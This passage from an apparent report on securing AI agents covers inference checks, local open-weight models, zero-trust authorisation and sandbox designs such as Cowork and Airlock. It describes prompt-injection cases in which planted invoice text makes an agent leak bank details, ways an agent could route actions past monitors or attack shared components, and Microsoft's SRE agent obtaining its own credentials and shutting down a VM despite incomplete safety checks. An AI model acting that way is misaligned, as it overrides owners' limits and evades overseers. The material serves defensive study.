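The only remaining checks are those beyond the device. These can still work, because an agent that harms other people usually has to act on something those people control, such as a bank account, a mail server or a social media platform. Those services can refuse a request whatever model produced it, and some could require attestation first. However, a request made with a stolen login may look authorised. In one group of thefts that Anthropic investigated, most intrusions began with compromised credentials.

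For a few harms, even checks on effects are missing. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the dangerous effect is that somebody now knows how, and no operating system or bank receives a request it could refuse. A check on inference may be the only one that can act in time. The claim that local models leave checks on effects intact therefore applies to agents' actions, but not to dangerous knowledge.

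Most owners probably belong to neither group. They don't object to oversight but will never write a policy for a container. For them, whether any check exists depends on the defaults of the operating system and the agent.

### How far open-weight models trail

The provider's checkpoint is more useful if the models that bypass it are much weaker. Open-weight models are currently a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on a general index as of 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

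Such figures depend on the day they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap, which is a steadier measure, at four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. All of these figures compare publicly available models, so the gap to companies' private models is larger.

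The lag is somewhat longer for hacking skills, which matter most if the agent might attack the device or its neighbours. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. Despite this lag, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

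### What fits on a laptop

The leading open-weight models are too large for most people's computers. A model's parameters need roughly their number multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to give bytes. Developers can store each parameter less precisely to save memory, usually at some cost in quality. The table applies this rule to three models, ignoring the extra memory that a model needs while it runs:

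| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits each | At 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron | about 70 billion | 35 GB | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | 71 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | about 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 275 GB |

*Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) describes a new Microsoft laptop with 128 GB of memory that can run models of more than 120 billion parameters. Prices for the range start at $2,599. Nemotron would fit easily at 2 bits per parameter. Microsoft also plans to optimise DeepSeek V4 Flash for the same kind of machine, though that model would need to use fewer than 4 bits per parameter to fit. Ergo would not fit at either precision.

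Microsoft advertises these laptops as offering last year's frontier capabilities, and larger deskside machines as offering last quarter's. These are marketing claims, but they agree with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. Someone with a server therefore seems able to use a new capability without going through the provider's checks after a few months, and someone with a good laptop after about a year.

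A year's delay rules out little everyday agent work. Coding agents with shell access were already in wide use a year ago, and the invoice script is easy for them. Microsoft is also preparing a compressed coding model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, to run on the device. The company has published figures on memory and speed, but not on how often a compressed model finishes a long task or how well it resists instructions planted in a file. Both would matter to an owner choosing between local and remote models.

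### Work split between the laptop and the cloud

Many agents will use both local and cloud models. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) reported in October that many agent tasks in Windows would run locally. Copilot uses models on the PC for some tasks and the cloud when necessary, an approach Microsoft calls hybrid intelligence. An experimental version relies on HydraFusion, a system from Microsoft's GitHub division that divides work among models. *GitHub's Brand-New Project HydraFusion Crushes Opus 5 On Cost* (Shanahan, 2026) explains that HydraFusion can have one model draft a solution, another criticise it, and a stronger one take over if the first attempt isn't good enough. The models can come from different providers.

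This means each provider sees only part of the agent's work. Suppose the invoice task takes fifty calls to a model, and the router, the program that chooses where each call goes, sends ten of them to the cloud. Those ten are not a random sample, because a router designed to save money will send out the hard steps, such as finding a bug in the script, and run the easy ones, such as deleting a folder, locally. The cloud provider might then help debug `summarise.py` without receiving the instruction, planted in an invoice, that told the agent to send the bank details away.

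The problem is worse if the agent can influence the routing, because it could send its bad actions down the unchecked path. The earlier arithmetic about evasion applies here unchanged.

The router could also log all of the agent's inference, including the part that never leaves the laptop, because every call goes through it, whichever model answers. This would work only if the router were outside the agent's control and the agent had no other way to call a model. The router also controls which of the user's data goes to the cloud, so its cloud connections need the same egress rules as any others. An unwilling owner could remove the router, as with the other checks on the device.

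### Proposals to restore a check on local inference

Although the provider can't watch a local model, the developer can try to restrain it before release by training it to refuse harmful requests. AISI reports that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse such training. Even if they couldn't, the training would not be mediation, because it relies on the model itself, which the overseer has decided not to trust. It still helps a cooperative owner, who has no wish to remove it and benefits if the model refuses a planted instruction.

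Hardware restrictions would act from outside the model. A chip might run only approved models or report unusually large workloads. But a processor receives long lists of numbers to multiply, and the semantic gap between those numbers and the agent's actions is enormous. The chip cannot distinguish a summary of invoices from a fraudulent letter, so it could at most enforce a rule about which models may run. To stop someone from running a slightly altered copy of a forbidden model, it might have to refuse every program that lacked an approved signature. That would give manufacturers control over everything people compute on their own machines, even though the check could not detect what an agent was doing.

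Such a rule would also come late, because PC makers already build tens of millions of business laptops a year with hardware for local AI, according to Millward. Restrictions look more feasible for the expensive machines that can hold a model like Ergo, because there are fewer of them and fewer private owners to object. Those machines run the strongest open-weight models, so restricting them alone might still cover the most worrying cases for a while.

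Licence terms are much easier to introduce. A developer could forbid certain uses, or require anyone who runs an agent on the model to keep a monitor in place. The Open Source Definition, a widely used standard, doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses would not count as open source. That is a small obstacle in practice, since Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the definition's requirement for information about training data.

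A licence's main weakness is that it has no enforcement point, so it can't stop a request. A company with lawyers may install a monitor to comply, but somebody has to discover a violation before anyone can sue. Terms aimed at hosting companies would be more useful, because a host is easy to find, has a business to lose, and already receives the prompts. A licence could require the host to maintain the kind of check that a closed provider has.

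Legislation that depends on providers has a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that responsibility divides neatly among known parties. Both assumptions hold less well for agents, and even less well for a local open-weight agent. The model's developer can't monitor it after release, and the person who connected it to a shell may be a private individual, such as a teenager at home.

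The one sure way to keep inference subject to a check is not to release the weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open-weight releases in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases alone would have changed little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese and open-weight models would still have trailed the closed frontier by 93 days in December. Delaying release is a more modest option, and its value depends on what others do with the extra time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same capability becomes available to everyone without safeguards.

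## Zero-trust architecture and checks at the resource

A company can't rely on a monitor on each employee's laptop to protect its payments database, because an attacker may disable the monitor or nobody may have installed one. The company can instead put a check in front of the database. Zero trust, a security approach built on this idea, authorises each request to a resource on its own merits, never because of its network location.

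### Decision points and enforcement points

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of zero trust, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207. Companies traditionally guarded the edge of their network and gave people broad access once they were inside. An attacker who got past the edge could move easily from one machine to the next. Under zero trust, defenders assume that an attacker is already on the network, much as Anderson assumed in 1972 that the malicious user already had legitimate access.

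A policy decision point decides whether to allow each request. A policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource, then opens or refuses the connection. These two components correspond to the decider and enforcer that Loscocco and colleagues described, except that both can run on machines the requester doesn't control. The decision can depend on the requester's identity, the condition of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and past behaviour. The decision point can later withdraw its approval and have the connection closed.

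Rose and colleagues call the area behind the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed one security check walk around without further screening. The enforcement point can't apply rules to anything that happens beyond it, so it should be close to the resource to keep the zone as small as possible.

Checking requests at the resource makes complete mediation much easier for remote effects. An agent on a laptop can reach the payments database by many paths, but they all end at the database, so one check there can cover a shell script, a background process and an open-weight model unknown to the company. The check still works if an attacker has taken over the laptop's kernel. The company has to list the ways into the database, including backups, copies and administrators' consoles, but that list is shorter than a list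 of paths on the laptop and is under the company's control.

The check also depends on a trusted computing base. Someone who takes over the decision point can grant access to everything it protects, and if it goes offline, employees may be unable to work. But the decision point runs on servers that the company can guard, so they are closer to the Air Force's computer rooms than a laptop is.

How close this comes to complete mediation also depends on how often the check runs. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but under one of their seven tenets, access is granted per session and the check may have happened only "sometime recently". This matters little for a person who opens a few records an hour, but an agent could read a whole table in one session, so a single stored decision would cover far more records.

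### BeyondCorp and its human users

BeyondCorp, which Google introduced in 2014, is the best-known early example of zero trust. It checked the user's identity and the state of the device, and gave no advantage to connections from inside the corporate network. An employee in a café went through the same check as one in the office.

Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work on security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, argue in *Beyond Zero* that agents have made three of BeyondCorp's assumptions inadequate: that users are human, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right unit of trust. In their example, an agent called SalesGenie is authorised to read sales reports but tries to query a confidential strategy document in Google Drive. The BeyondCorp check allows the request because the agent, the employee who prompted it and the machine all have valid credentials.

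The proposed successor, Beyond Zero, decides whether to allow this particular action on this document. Its policy requires a relevant work assignment. This employee has none, so they must confirm that they intended the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. An accurate access list on the document could also have stopped the request, but keeping such lists accurate for every document in a large company is hard.

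Beyond Zero applies fixed rules first and then uses AI to assess context and intent. This is the safer arrangement as long as the AI can only add restrictions. But Valente and Zalewski expect that a mature system could drop some security checks when the AI rates the risk as low, which would make the AI's mistakes more dangerous. Their paper gives no error rates. Google says later papers will share data from its implementation.

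### One request to a company database

Suppose the invoice agent has to compare its forty invoices with the company's payments database. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare in August 2026, describes a way to handle such requests. The steps below mostly follow that design and add a device check from Rose and colleagues.

The agent first proves its identity with a cryptographic key. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, is one way to issue such keys. The user signs in separately, and the company's identity service checks the laptop's reported condition, such as its system version and missing updates.

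The service then issues a token that identifies the agent, the user it is acting for and the task. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, has an extension with a field for the program acting on someone's behalf, so the token can name both the agent and the user. The token expires after ten minutes. It is tied to a key held by the harness, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls, so a thief without that key can't use the token.

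The token's rights are the overlap of four sets:

*allowed = T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ R*

*T* is what the task's template permits, *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the agent's service may do, and *R* is what the database's owner permits. Suppose the user may read payments, suppliers and salaries, and may also change payments. The template permits only reading payments and suppliers, and *A* and *R* also allow this. The agent can therefore only read those two tables. If an instruction planted in an invoice leads the agent to look up salaries, the request fails even though the user may read them.

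When the agent asks for October's payments to one supplier, the enforcement point passes the request to the decision point, which compares it with these rights and allows it. The enforcement point records the operation, the tables involved and the identities behind the request.

| Step | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The requester can use the agent's key | No other program can use that key |
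| User identity | Someone signed in as this user | The user wanted this task done |
| Device state | The laptop reported an acceptable condition | The report was honest and is still accurate |
| Short-lived credential | The token is current and the sender has the matching key | The harness is working correctly |
| Decision | The rules allow this operation | The rules suit the task |
| Log | The enforcement point handled this request | Nobody has altered the log or misused the identities in it |

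If an attacker controls the laptop, the first four rows all become much weaker at once, because the attacker may be able to use the agent's key, the user's session and the harness. The decision still limits the damage, because the attacker couldn't read salaries through this task, though they could read payments and suppliers and perhaps start other tasks open to that user.

The ten-minute limit mainly protects against someone who steals a token and uses it later. At 100 records a second, an attacker who is already active could read 60,000 records before the token expires.

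Under DPoP, the standard that Silverlock discusses, the proof made with the harness's key covers the request's type and address, but not its body or the tool's arguments. The harness must therefore ensure that it sends exactly the request that passed the check, as Ciliberto and colleagues also required.

None of the six steps identifies the model. If the user replaced a remote model with a local one inside the same program, every step could proceed as before. This is acceptable because the limits on the database don't depend on how the model behaves.

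### Whose authority a request carries

These checks protect the database from the requester, but they don't protect the requester's own data. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the agent uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork's network proxy had to allow traffic to that service because the product can't work without it. The service's own check worked correctly when it accepted the upload, because the attacker's key was valid and its owner was entitled to store files in that account.

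Anthropic concluded that an entry on a list of approved destinations is a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. By approving its own service for requests to the model, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. A code-hosting site presents the same problem, since one address can serve both a company's private projects and a stranger's public ones.

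Anthropic's fix was a proxy that requires the session's own token. The proxy had to run inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from a request by any other program. The servers can determine whose authority a request carries, but only the virtual machine has the information about whose authority it should carry. Because the proxy runs there, an agent that gained full control of the guest system might be able to interfere with it.

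A company that puts a good check on its own database still needs an egress check for its data, because it can limit what the agent reads from the database but cannot control whether another service accepts a copy.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can take action to fix them. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. Microsoft's August 2026 account, written after a year in production, describes four mistakes that the agent made without any attacker:

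- When its access to GitHub expired, it obtained new credentials for itself.
- It sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service because it had no tool for reading images.
- It found a customer's secret and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- It shut down a virtual machine even though a logging failure had interrupted its safety checks after the third of five.

Microsoft had given the agent instructions and set up checks, but the agent could reach some of them. Microsoft therefore moved the code that enforces policy and supplies credentials out of the environment where the agent's code runs. The agent's code now runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a boundary outside the machine blocks network connections by default.

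Programs inside the machine still have to log in to services such as GitHub, so they receive a handle, a placeholder that a proxy outside the machine exchanges for a real credential. Claude Code's sandbox can use placeholders too, but Microsoft's are narrower. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for one GitHub project doesn't work for another, so approving the site no longer grants access to everything on it. The handle can also be much shorter-lived than the credential it stands for. Microsoft's documentation gives a lifetime of about an hour for one type of token the agent uses.

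The agent was authorised to shut down the virtual machine, so better credentials would not have prevented the shutdown. Microsoft's current rule lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. The company considers this safe but too crude, since restarting a test machine and restarting a critical one need the same approval. It is building a separate guard that evaluates the operation, its target and the evidence supporting the operation, but says this is the least settled part of the design.

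The agent also serves whole teams, so a junior employee might try to use it for something only an administrator may do. Microsoft requires that the agent never give callers more authority than they already have. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can temporarily use a person's permissions when its own aren't enough, but only an administrator can authorise this.

Shared memory makes such rules much harder to enforce. In Silverlock's example, an agent summarises a source that only Alice may read, and Bob then asks the agent a question. The check on the source happened earlier and correctly allowed Alice's request. To protect the information from Bob, the system would have to track where it came from through the model's context and into every answer. Silverlock doesn't know of any widely deployed system that does this from start to finish.

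Microsoft published no figures on how many mistakes the redesign prevented or how much more work the agent now does unattended. It reported two gaps that it had since closed. An action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel, and an outside tool server could expand what it offered after the company had approved it. The first gap was a straightforward failure of complete mediation, even though the system was designed to enforce limits from outside the agent.

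The design is also easier to apply in a cloud service than on a laptop, because Microsoft controls the environment where the agent runs. A company could use the same kind of credential proxy for its employees' agents, but those agents might find other credentials on the laptop.

### Local files and copied data

An agent can read `bank.csv` or delete photographs on the user's own disk without sending a request to any server, so no remote enforcement point can stop it. Zero trust can't prevent this unless there is also a check on the laptop.

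A company can reduce the problem by keeping its documents on a server. But the agent has to read a document to work on it, and the server can't control what then happens to the copy on the laptop.

In Silverlock's design, a "Trust Ratchet" removes some of the agent's abilities before the agent receives protected data, to limit what it can do afterwards. In one example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a short summary for the finance team. It starts with permission to open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the agent until every enforcement point has confirmed that this permission is gone. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case, but the agent can no longer open one. It can regain the permission only in a new task.

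The system doesn't have to recognise the planted instruction or judge the agent's intentions, but it also blocks honest support cases for the rest of the task. Silverlock presents the ratchet as an architecture with a worked example and reports no trials. The ratchet works only if the harness and the network controls cover everything the agent can do. On a laptop, it therefore needs the same local checks that were described as hard to guarantee in earlier sections.

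### Agents in a person's session

An agent that uses a person's valid session looks like that person to the resource. Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop might still reach the employee database. They also warned that attackers might trick software agents into acting on their behalf, and that an agent might need only an API key where a person would need a second proof of identity.

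NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, applies this concern to local agents that run in the user's account, because the organisation may be unable to tell who took an action. This is even harder for services open to the general public, because they have little control over how their customers' agents identify themselves.

Unusual behaviour may reveal an agent. Valente and Zalewski mention a user who opens 500% more files than colleagues do, and an administrator who works fast enough to suggest help from an agent. But speed is weak evidence of harm when employees are allowed to use agents, and an agent trying to avoid notice could work slowly. Their system can also prompt the administrator to touch a security key. The touch proves that somebody was present with the key, but not that the person understood what the agent was about to do.

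Some services can distinguish agents' requests from people's if the agents' requests arrive by a particular route. Microsoft notes that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets customers write separate rules for requests that come through its MCP server and for direct requests. A company could use this to stop agents from deleting anything through that server. However, an agent that found the user's AWS key and used it to make a direct request would be subject to the rules for people.

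### Adoption and NIST's work on agent identity

Each resource also has to adopt the scheme. A company can put a gateway in front of an old database without changing the database, although a gateway shared by several systems may not protect each one separately. The company has less control over online services run by other companies. Valente and Zalewski want those services to accept decisions from a customer's own policy system, and want every request to identify the agent, the user and the task.

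Companies have begun to build parts of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported in April 2026 that Google's platform could give each agent its own cryptographic ID. Such an ID is much less useful at another company's service that doesn't recognise it.

NIST is trying to encourage common practice. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SP 800-207, could apply to agents. They also asked basic questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware.

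Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session, that the proposal had received more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration was still only planned at that point. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) summarizes the comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting more. The page now uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".

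In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting the tokens that give people and programs access to online services. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, so they can make an agent's credentials safer, but they don't settle how to identify the agent. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on agents, published in October, addresses that question.

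The project's first phase will cover agents used within organisations, where administrators have more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as an open-weight agent on a stranger's laptop. Even without a standard way to identify such an agent, an enforcement point can refuse its requests if it has no valid credentials, but an external agent that uses an employee's login is harder to handle.

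## Comparing designs that keep a checkpoint

Five designs cover most of the choices about where to check an agent's actions. A provider can run the agent on its own servers and let it reach the user's laptop only through a broker, a program that receives requests for the device and decides whether to carry them out. The laptop's owner can run the agent in a virtual machine on the laptop and send its traffic through a proxy, or rely on containment by the operating system, such as Microsoft's execution containers. A company can check authorisation at the resource, as zero trust does. Finally, a sensitive service can admit only devices that attest to the software they have loaded.

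### Claude Cowork's cloud sessions

Claude Cowork used to run on the user's computer and now usually reaches it through a broker. As of October 2026, Anthropic runs new sessions on its own servers by default, including the agent loop and any code the agent writes. Each session gets a sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. The sandbox can't connect to private network addresses, so a hijacked agent can't use it to explore the customer's network.

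If a user asked Cowork to summarise the forty invoices, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The user connects the invoice folder in the Claude Desktop app.
2. The agent requests the invoices. The desktop app receives the request over a connection that Anthropic operates, checks it against the user's permissions and sends back copies.
3. The agent writes `summarise.py` and runs it in the sandbox.
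4. The script requests exchange rates. Its traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved destinations and which the sandbox can't reconfigure.
5. The agent emails the summary through a connector, a link to a service such as Gmail. Anthropic's servers make this call, and the token that authorises it never enters the sandbox.

If the user closes the desktop app during a session, the session keeps running but loses both the check and its access to the laptop. In contrast, if a component of Claude Code's local sandbox is missing, commands can by default run without the sandbox.

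The agent's code also runs on a different machine from the user's files. The agent can't exploit a flaw in the laptop's kernel unless it first gets something harmful through the desktop app. It might do that by saving a malicious script in the connected folder and waiting for the user to run it.

### Actions the broker doesn't check

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude can read or do with the access a user has granted.

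The largest gap is computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's own applications. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* acknowledges that no sandbox separates Claude from those applications. Claude asks permission for each application, but the connected folders no longer limit which files it can open. With permission to use a spreadsheet program, it could open `bank.csv` from anywhere on the disk. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but this protection doesn't cover computer use. Claude tries connectors first, then the browser, and controls the screen only when neither works, so the gap matters most for programs that have no connector.

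A check on network requests could cover part of this gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a browser. It checks web requests instead of clicks, because an agent can't change anything on a website without sending a request. This check wouldn't help when an agent edits a spreadsheet on the local disk.

Cowork's list of approved destinations doesn't apply to web search, MCP servers, or the tool that fetches web pages, although that tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. The desktop app checks each call to a local MCP server, but the server carries out the call with the user's full access. Anthropic says that if an administrator disables these servers, cloud sessions can use only the file tools on that device, which are limited to connected folders.

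A checkpoint may still let a harmful action through. If the user has set an email connector to "Always allow", an instruction planted in an invoice could make Claude send suppliers' bank details to a stranger. In automatic mode, a model reviews most actions before they run, but it skips connector tools set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks them as destructive. In "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing reviews the agent's actions.

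The user has to trust Anthropic to run the sandbox and the proxy properly, to protect the connector tokens, and to write a desktop app that enforces its own rules. The app is a separate check on the agent, but not on Anthropic, which supplies and updates it. A company's EDR software can't observe the cloud session, so the company also depends on Anthropic for records of what happened there.

### Five designs in three cases

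How much each design covers depends on where the model runs and whether the device owner wants oversight. The table shows which effects remain subject to a check:

| Design | Hosted model, willing owner | Local open-weight model, willing owner | Local model, owner rejects oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote agent with a broker | File requests, connector calls, network traffic from the agent's code | None, unless the owner moves the agent to a separate machine | None |
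| Local virtual machine with egress control | Access to files outside the shared folder, network connections | The same | None |
| Containment by the operating system | File access and connections by contained programs | The same | None |
| Authorisation at the resource | Actions on that resource | The same | The same |
| Attested devices | Admission to the service | The same | The same |

The broker doesn't help with a local model because the design depends on keeping the agent off the device. A company could restore that separation by running an open-weight model and its agent on its own server, with a broker on each laptop, but a household probably wouldn't.

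A virtual machine works equally well with either kind of model. Its main gaps are damage inside the shared folder, misuse of approved destinations, and tools that run outside it. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that prevents the first problem. The agent can read the user's project but cannot write to it, so it works on a copy. Someone then has to transfer the finished changes to the original, which gives them a chance to review the changes first.

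The same design puts a proxy between the agent and whatever model it uses, including a local one, which restores a check on inference if the owner is willing to use it. With local AI, if the user and the agent both need the graphics processor, the agent runs in a container, which the designers consider a weaker boundary than a virtual machine. An owner might avoid this by keeping the agent in the virtual machine and running only the model outside it.

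Containment by the operating system also works wherever the model runs. NVIDIA offers OpenShell, an open-source program that runs an agent in a sandbox and enforces rules on its files, network connections and processes from outside the agent. It can keep sensitive material with a local model and send other work to a remote one when the owner's policy allows. In one of NVIDIA's published set-ups, the sandboxed agent uses a model served entirely from the user's own hardware. The protection covers only programs started inside the sandbox, and it fails if the agent can exploit the kernel, which the sandbox shares with the rest of the system.

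An owner who rejects oversight can choose not to install any of the first three designs. Much of what an agent without oversight does to the owner's own files is the owner's business. The more serious losses involve other people's data on the laptop and attacks on services that have no good check of their own.

Authorisation at the resource keeps a checkpoint in place because someone other than the device's owner controls it, but it may approve a request made with a stolen login. Attestation can help, since a payments service that requires both a valid login and an approved device would refuse a thief who had only the login. But it couldn't stop an owner who runs an unmonitored agent on another machine and types the agent's suggestions into an approved laptop.

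### Covering each other's gaps

A virtual machine and authorisation at the resource make a good pair because one protects the laptop and the other protects the remote system. Suppose that the invoice agent works in a virtual machine and has permission to read payments and suppliers in the company's database, but not salaries:

| Attempted action | Virtual machine with egress control | Authorisation at the database |
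|---|---|---|
| Read `bank.csv` outside the shared folder | Blocks it | Receives no request |
| Look up salaries | May see only a permitted connection | Blocks it |
| Upload copied payment records to a stranger | Blocks the destination | Can't follow the copy |
| Delete an invoice in the shared folder | Allows it, unless the folder is read-only | Receives no request |
| Send payment records through an approved email service | May allow it | Can't follow the copy |

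Together the two designs stop three of the five actions, and each alone would stop at most two. A read-only folder would stop the deletion. The email is harder to stop because the agent is allowed both to read the records and to use the service. Stopping it requires a rule that connects these two permissions, such as Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, which would take away the email permission first.

In this example, most of the actions go through only one useful check. Using the virtual machine and the database together covers more actions than using either alone, but if the virtual machine fails, the database can't protect `bank.csv`. Two checks on the same action would provide a backup, though how good a backup depends on what the checks have in common.

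### Components that fail together

Suppose that each of two checks fails to stop an action 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that both checks also rely on some component that breaks 0.5% of the time and disables them together. The chance that both fail becomes

0.5% + (99.5% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.51%

This is about fifty times higher, even though neither check has become much worse by itself. The figures are invented and assume that failures are random. An agent trying to evade the checks would do better to attack the shared component.

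Operating-system containment and attestation both rely on the kernel. If an agent exploits a kernel flaw to escape its container, the attestation report does not change, so the payments service would still admit the device.

Separate sandboxes can have the same problem. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the shared service that let agents get around network restrictions in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident also let them communicate across sandboxes.

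Two components can lose their checkpoint at the same time if they depend on the same configuration file. Anthropic offers companies a version of Claude Desktop that runs shell commands in a local virtual machine and sends model requests to a provider the company chooses. An administrator can give it the address of a proxy or a script that selects one. According to Anthropic's documentation, requests fail if a fixed proxy is unreachable, but the app connects directly if it can't download the script. The virtual machine's shell downloads its own copy of the script and also connects directly if that fails. An outage of the server that holds the script could therefore remove the proxy from both the app and the shell. Anthropic advises companies that can't accept this to add rules on the network itself, which wouldn't depend on the script.

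A shared component does less harm when it fails closed. In April 2026, a faulty release of Claude Desktop stopped Cowork from starting for some users. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork not starting for some users* (2026) records a fix about two hours after the investigation began. A similar fault now could cut cloud sessions off from users' laptops, which would be a nuisance but would not give the agents any additional access.

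### A design with fewer shared parts

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) combines a virtual machine, an outside supervisor and attestation so that most of its guarantees don't depend on the laptop's main operating system. The agent and its supervisor run in separate virtual machines, and processor features protect the memory of each from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use alone, so its file and network requests have to go through the supervisor. These rules are meant to hold even if the agent takes over its own kernel and the host is malicious.

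The trusted computing base still includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including a full Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore planned for some of these parts to fail. The supervisor keeps the user's credentials, so an agent that reached the network by another route would not have them. It also sends its records to an outside append-only ledger, so an attacker who took over the supervisor could add false records but couldn't change earlier ones.

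Abdollahi and colleagues measured the slowdown on twelve tasks, each repeated six times. The average task took 91.4 seconds, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds it took when the agent and its supervisor shared one virtual machine. Time spent on the local system rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but most of the total was spent waiting for the remote model. Turning on the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds. A local model could change these proportions. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

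The figures are also approximate because the researchers had to imitate the required Arm features on an ordinary development board, as no commercial processor with those features was available. The guarantees don't cover physical attacks or misuse of services that the agent has permission to use. Attestation in this design shows that the two virtual machines started with the expected software and belong together, but the researchers note that it doesn't show that the agent is honest.

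### Privacy in the cloud

The clearest drawback of a remote agent is that the provider processes the user's files. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that folders stay on the user's computer and that Claude fetches copies of only the files a task needs. Deleting a session also deletes those copies, though *Get started with Cowork* says a deleted task may remain in Anthropic's storage for up to 30 days.

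A local agent with a hosted model also sends the provider whatever the model reads, which narrows the difference between it and a cloud session. How much depends on how the agent does the work. If `summarise.py` runs on the laptop, it can total the forty invoices and pass only the totals to the model. In a cloud session, all forty invoices have to leave the laptop before the script can open them, even if the model never reads them.

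On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) to the cloud and removed the option to run them only on the user's computer. Users who want to keep files on their laptop have to switch to another product. Anthropic suggests Claude Code, which has different checks, including a sandbox that is off by default.

Companies have a middle option in the version of Claude Desktop that uses a provider of their choice. This version sends conversations only to that provider and stores them on the local machine, apart from any remote sessions or logs the company sets up. An employee can bypass this setup by signing in to an ordinary Claude account, unless the administrator has restricted the device.

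### Delay, lost functions and few suppliers

Moving the agent to the cloud has drawbacks, but it lets tasks continue after the user closes the laptop. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* reports that very large files may be slower, that users can search past sessions only by title, and that working files disappear when the session ends unless Claude gives them to the user.

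Local isolation also adds delay. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that a container or a small virtual machine can be disproportionate for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. If the container took 200 milliseconds to start, the command would take five times as long. Sandlock instead uses restrictions built into Linux and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, but it shares the host's kernel. Heavier isolation can still be tolerable when the model's processing takes much longer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party apps from one another, added less than 30% to the time of most queries in its tests.

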